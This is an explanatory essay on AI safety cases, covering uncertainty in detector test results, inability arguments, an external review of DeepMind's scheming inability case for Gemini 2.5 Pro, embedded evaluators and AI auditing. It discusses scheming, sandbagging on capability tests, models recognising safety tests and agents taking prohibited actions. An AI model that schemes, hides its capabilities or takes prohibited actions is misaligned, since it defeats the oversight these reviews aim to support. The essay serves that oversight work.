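The label check produces an opinion of its own. With 997 correct labels and three wrong ones, the belief that a label can be trusted is 997/1,002, or about 0.995. An operation called trust discounting then multiplies the belief and disbelief from the tests by this number, t:

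b′ = tb, d′ = td, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′

Discounting turns some of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty. The tests now count as weaker evidence, although the detector has not failed any more of them. Discounting again for representativeness, with an assumed t of 0.99, gives a final estimate of 98.76%. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution, from which one can calculate a 95% interval.

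| Evidence considered | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4–99.6% |
| … and doubts about labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2–99.8% |
| … and doubts about representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3–99.9% |

The final estimate is still above 98%, but the lower end of the interval is not, so the developers cannot claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets its target. The final opinion is as uncertain as one based on only 131 tests with no doubts about their labels or representativeness. Even ten million tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.0150 to 0.0149, because nearly all of it comes from those doubts.

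The weak point is the 0.99 for trust in representativeness. The developers can calculate the trust in the labels from a sample, but this figure is largely a judgement, and it decides the result. With 0.999 instead, the lower end of the interval would be almost exactly 98%. The discounting is also rather pessimistic. A sample with three wrong labels in 1,000 is compatible with at most about 0.9% wrong labels overall. Even if every wrong label caused a mistake by the detector to be counted as correct, the detector would still be right at least 98.6% of the time, compared with a lower end of 98.2% under subjective logic.

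Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how well such distributions match the real statistical uncertainty. In their own experiment, a network recognised 470 of 480 roadworks signs, or 98%. After accounting for the sample size and how well the network's confidence scores matched its accuracy, they recommended assuming 94% at most. When they also assumed that the test data covered only 90% of the relevant combinations of conditions, the lower bound dropped to 70%.

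The method is therefore more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for deciding whether a detector passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) applies it to the choice of target values as well as to the test results. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the idea to systems in operation. For example, if a car's radar kept detecting pedestrians that the network had missed, trust in the test data should fall, and so should confidence in the top claim.

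### Arguing that a system lacks a capability

The detector at least has a target, but developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often have neither a complete specification nor a behavioural model. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model may not control when that model changes.

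Developers therefore use other kinds of argument. They can argue that a system is no more dangerous than the people or software it replaces, although often nobody has certified those either. They can also make an inability argument, which is that the system cannot cause a particular harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires. This argument depends only on what the AI model is capable of, so it doesn't require a prediction of how the model will tend to behave, which nobody can make reliably.

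An inability argument needs two premises, that the harm requires the capability and that the tests would find the capability if the AI model had it. The second is hard to establish because failed attempts cannot rule a capability out, and because a model might hide what it can do (sandbagging).

Habli and colleagues object instead that most safety cases for frontier AI consider the AI model apart from any particular use, so they offer little evidence about whether a hospital can safely use it to recommend treatments. A model with no dangerous capabilities can still recommend the wrong drug. Habli and colleagues want the argument about the AI model to be part of a larger case that covers the complete system and its ethical trade-offs.

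### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published an inability case about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro and has a simple structure:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
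- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reviewer has to challenge the premises or their meaning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) did both. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Each worked about a day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

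The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then examined its scope, worked out for themselves how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, checked every step of the argument for defeaters, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

Many of the reviewers' findings concerned undefined terms. The case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It does not specify whether "AI model" includes the tools and memory an agent would have. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also does not specify what would make it expire, although developers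 are working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence it relies on.

The first premise assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or case study behind this assumption, only an analogy with human employees. They also offer two counter-examples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

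Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage qualifies. Both incidents were also accidents, and an AI model trying to cause such a crash would have to recognise the opportunity and get its change approved. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary controls don't reliably stop a single bad change. An AI model with permission to release updates might need far less stealth than DeepMind assumes.

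To judge the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in DeepMind's tests. But the argument requires that the model lacked these abilities in deployment, and the reviewers found only weak confirmation of that, because the tests covered a narrow range of situational awareness and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

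The three counter-cases challenge reliance on these tests, on human oversight, and on product evidence alone. The last reverses the complaint that certification relies too much on process. Barrett and colleagues argue that industries such as aviation never accept product tests alone, and that a company's working practices also need assurance.

The reviewers recommend that AI developers:

- state which decision a safety case supports and which harms it covers
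- define the claimed property, and provide models of the system and of where it will be used
- state how long the case remains valid
- share the analysis of hazards from which they derived their safety requirements
- estimate the remaining risks and explain why these are acceptable.

They also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear case and its tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

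The review has three limitations. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had written it only as research. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, took part in the review, so its favourable verdict on the method is not independent. The objections to the case do not depend on that verdict, because anyone can check whether the case defines severe harm.

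The argument would also be harder to make for newer AI models, because some now recognise most safety tests, which is one form of situational awareness. A case for such a model would have to rely mainly on the model's lack of stealth, or on safeguards that work even if the model is capable of causing harm.

### Confirmation bias

The developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The standard warning is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the review as evidence that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety.

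A safety case can encourage the bias because it starts with the conclusion and is then built to support it. Suppose an AI model fails a test of stealth. That fits the claim that it lacks stealth, and a developer might stop there. Suppose also that a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time because it sometimes hides what it can do. Someone who was 50% confident in the claim before the test should then be only 61% confident, because a model with the ability would also fail often.

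The main response to confirmation bias is the search for defeaters, which requires developers to write down reasons why they might be wrong. But developers can choose defeaters that they know how to answer. Chen and colleagues list handling confirmation bias in practice among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

It is better to have someone other than the developer look for the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues began by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they take from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. They also recommend that reviewers work out the possible routes to harm on their own before reading the developer's list. Reviewers who read the list first tend to look for faults in the hazards it names and are less likely to think of others.

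Reviewers who set out to find faults have a bias too, since they can find something wrong with almost any case. The DeepMind review lists departures from the prescribed notation alongside doubts about the central premise. Whoever decides on deployment needs to know which objections would change the decision. It would help if the developer answered the review and the reviewers replied, but Barrett and colleagues completed only the first round of such an exchange.

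There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases mostly because they seem sensible, and defend them as a way of thinking about safety rather than as a document. That defence is plausible but hard to test. Researchers could more easily test the reviews, by planting known flaws in a set of safety cases and counting how many of the flaws reviewers find with and without a structured search for defeaters.

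### Evaluators inside the companies

Barrett and colleagues could criticise only what DeepMind had published. Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have had much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, now had nearly the same access as its own employees. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's reason is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help attackers.

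Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

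The first results show how much this exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers cannot judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

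METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend for confidential evidence, which is that developers state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Readers then know which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

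Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

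Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The access may be similar, but a bank supervisor acts for a public authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing still has some value because a company that ignores a published warning has to explain itself to customers, investors and regulators. Gyges is right that publishing doesn't give METR the power to stop anything, though the criticism would be much weaker if evaluators had a legal right to stay.

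OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Delays matter most just before a model is due out, when the findings could still affect the decision to release it.

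Even a company with nothing scandalous to hide has reasons to limit what it publishes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer who documents a system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and opposing lawyers, a risk that less open developers avoid. Buyers who cannot tell which product is safer will not pay more for it. In a 2026 survey cited in the paper, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An evaluator who sees the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion can reduce the risk of disclosure, provided that buyers trust the evaluator.

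### Auditing without an agreed specification

Outside review is also becoming part of US policy, so far through voluntary commitments. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

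A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. The AI auditors will start without an equivalent, and standards for internal controls may not specify how an AI model has to behave. They can still check a good deal:

- whether the AI model that the company tested is the one it released, and how many versions it tried first
- whether the company does what it has promised in public, for example by running the tests its own safety framework requires
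- whether the conclusions in its safety case follow from the evidence, and whether anyone has resolved the defeaters
- whether an independent team gets similar results when it repeats a sample of the tests

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in independent review, as well as access.

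These checks can show that a company's account of its system is accurate, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Until society does, an auditor can state their own threshold, as Barrett and colleagues do, and make the finding conditional on it. For example, the auditor might conclude that if severe harm begins at $1 billion, the evidence is too weak to support deployment. Readers who prefer another threshold can then see what would change.

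Auditing companies only against their own promises would also reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that its agent will take a prohibited action in at most one task in 10,000, and an auditor measures two in 10,000. Another developer promises "appropriate safeguards", and its agent takes prohibited actions in 50 tasks in 10,000. The first developer fails its audit and the second may pass, although the second developer's agent takes prohibited actions 25 times as often. To prevent this, auditors can agree on a common list of prohibited actions, measure every company's agents on the same tasks, and publish the rates with their uncertainty. They can do this before anyone has decided which rate is acceptable.
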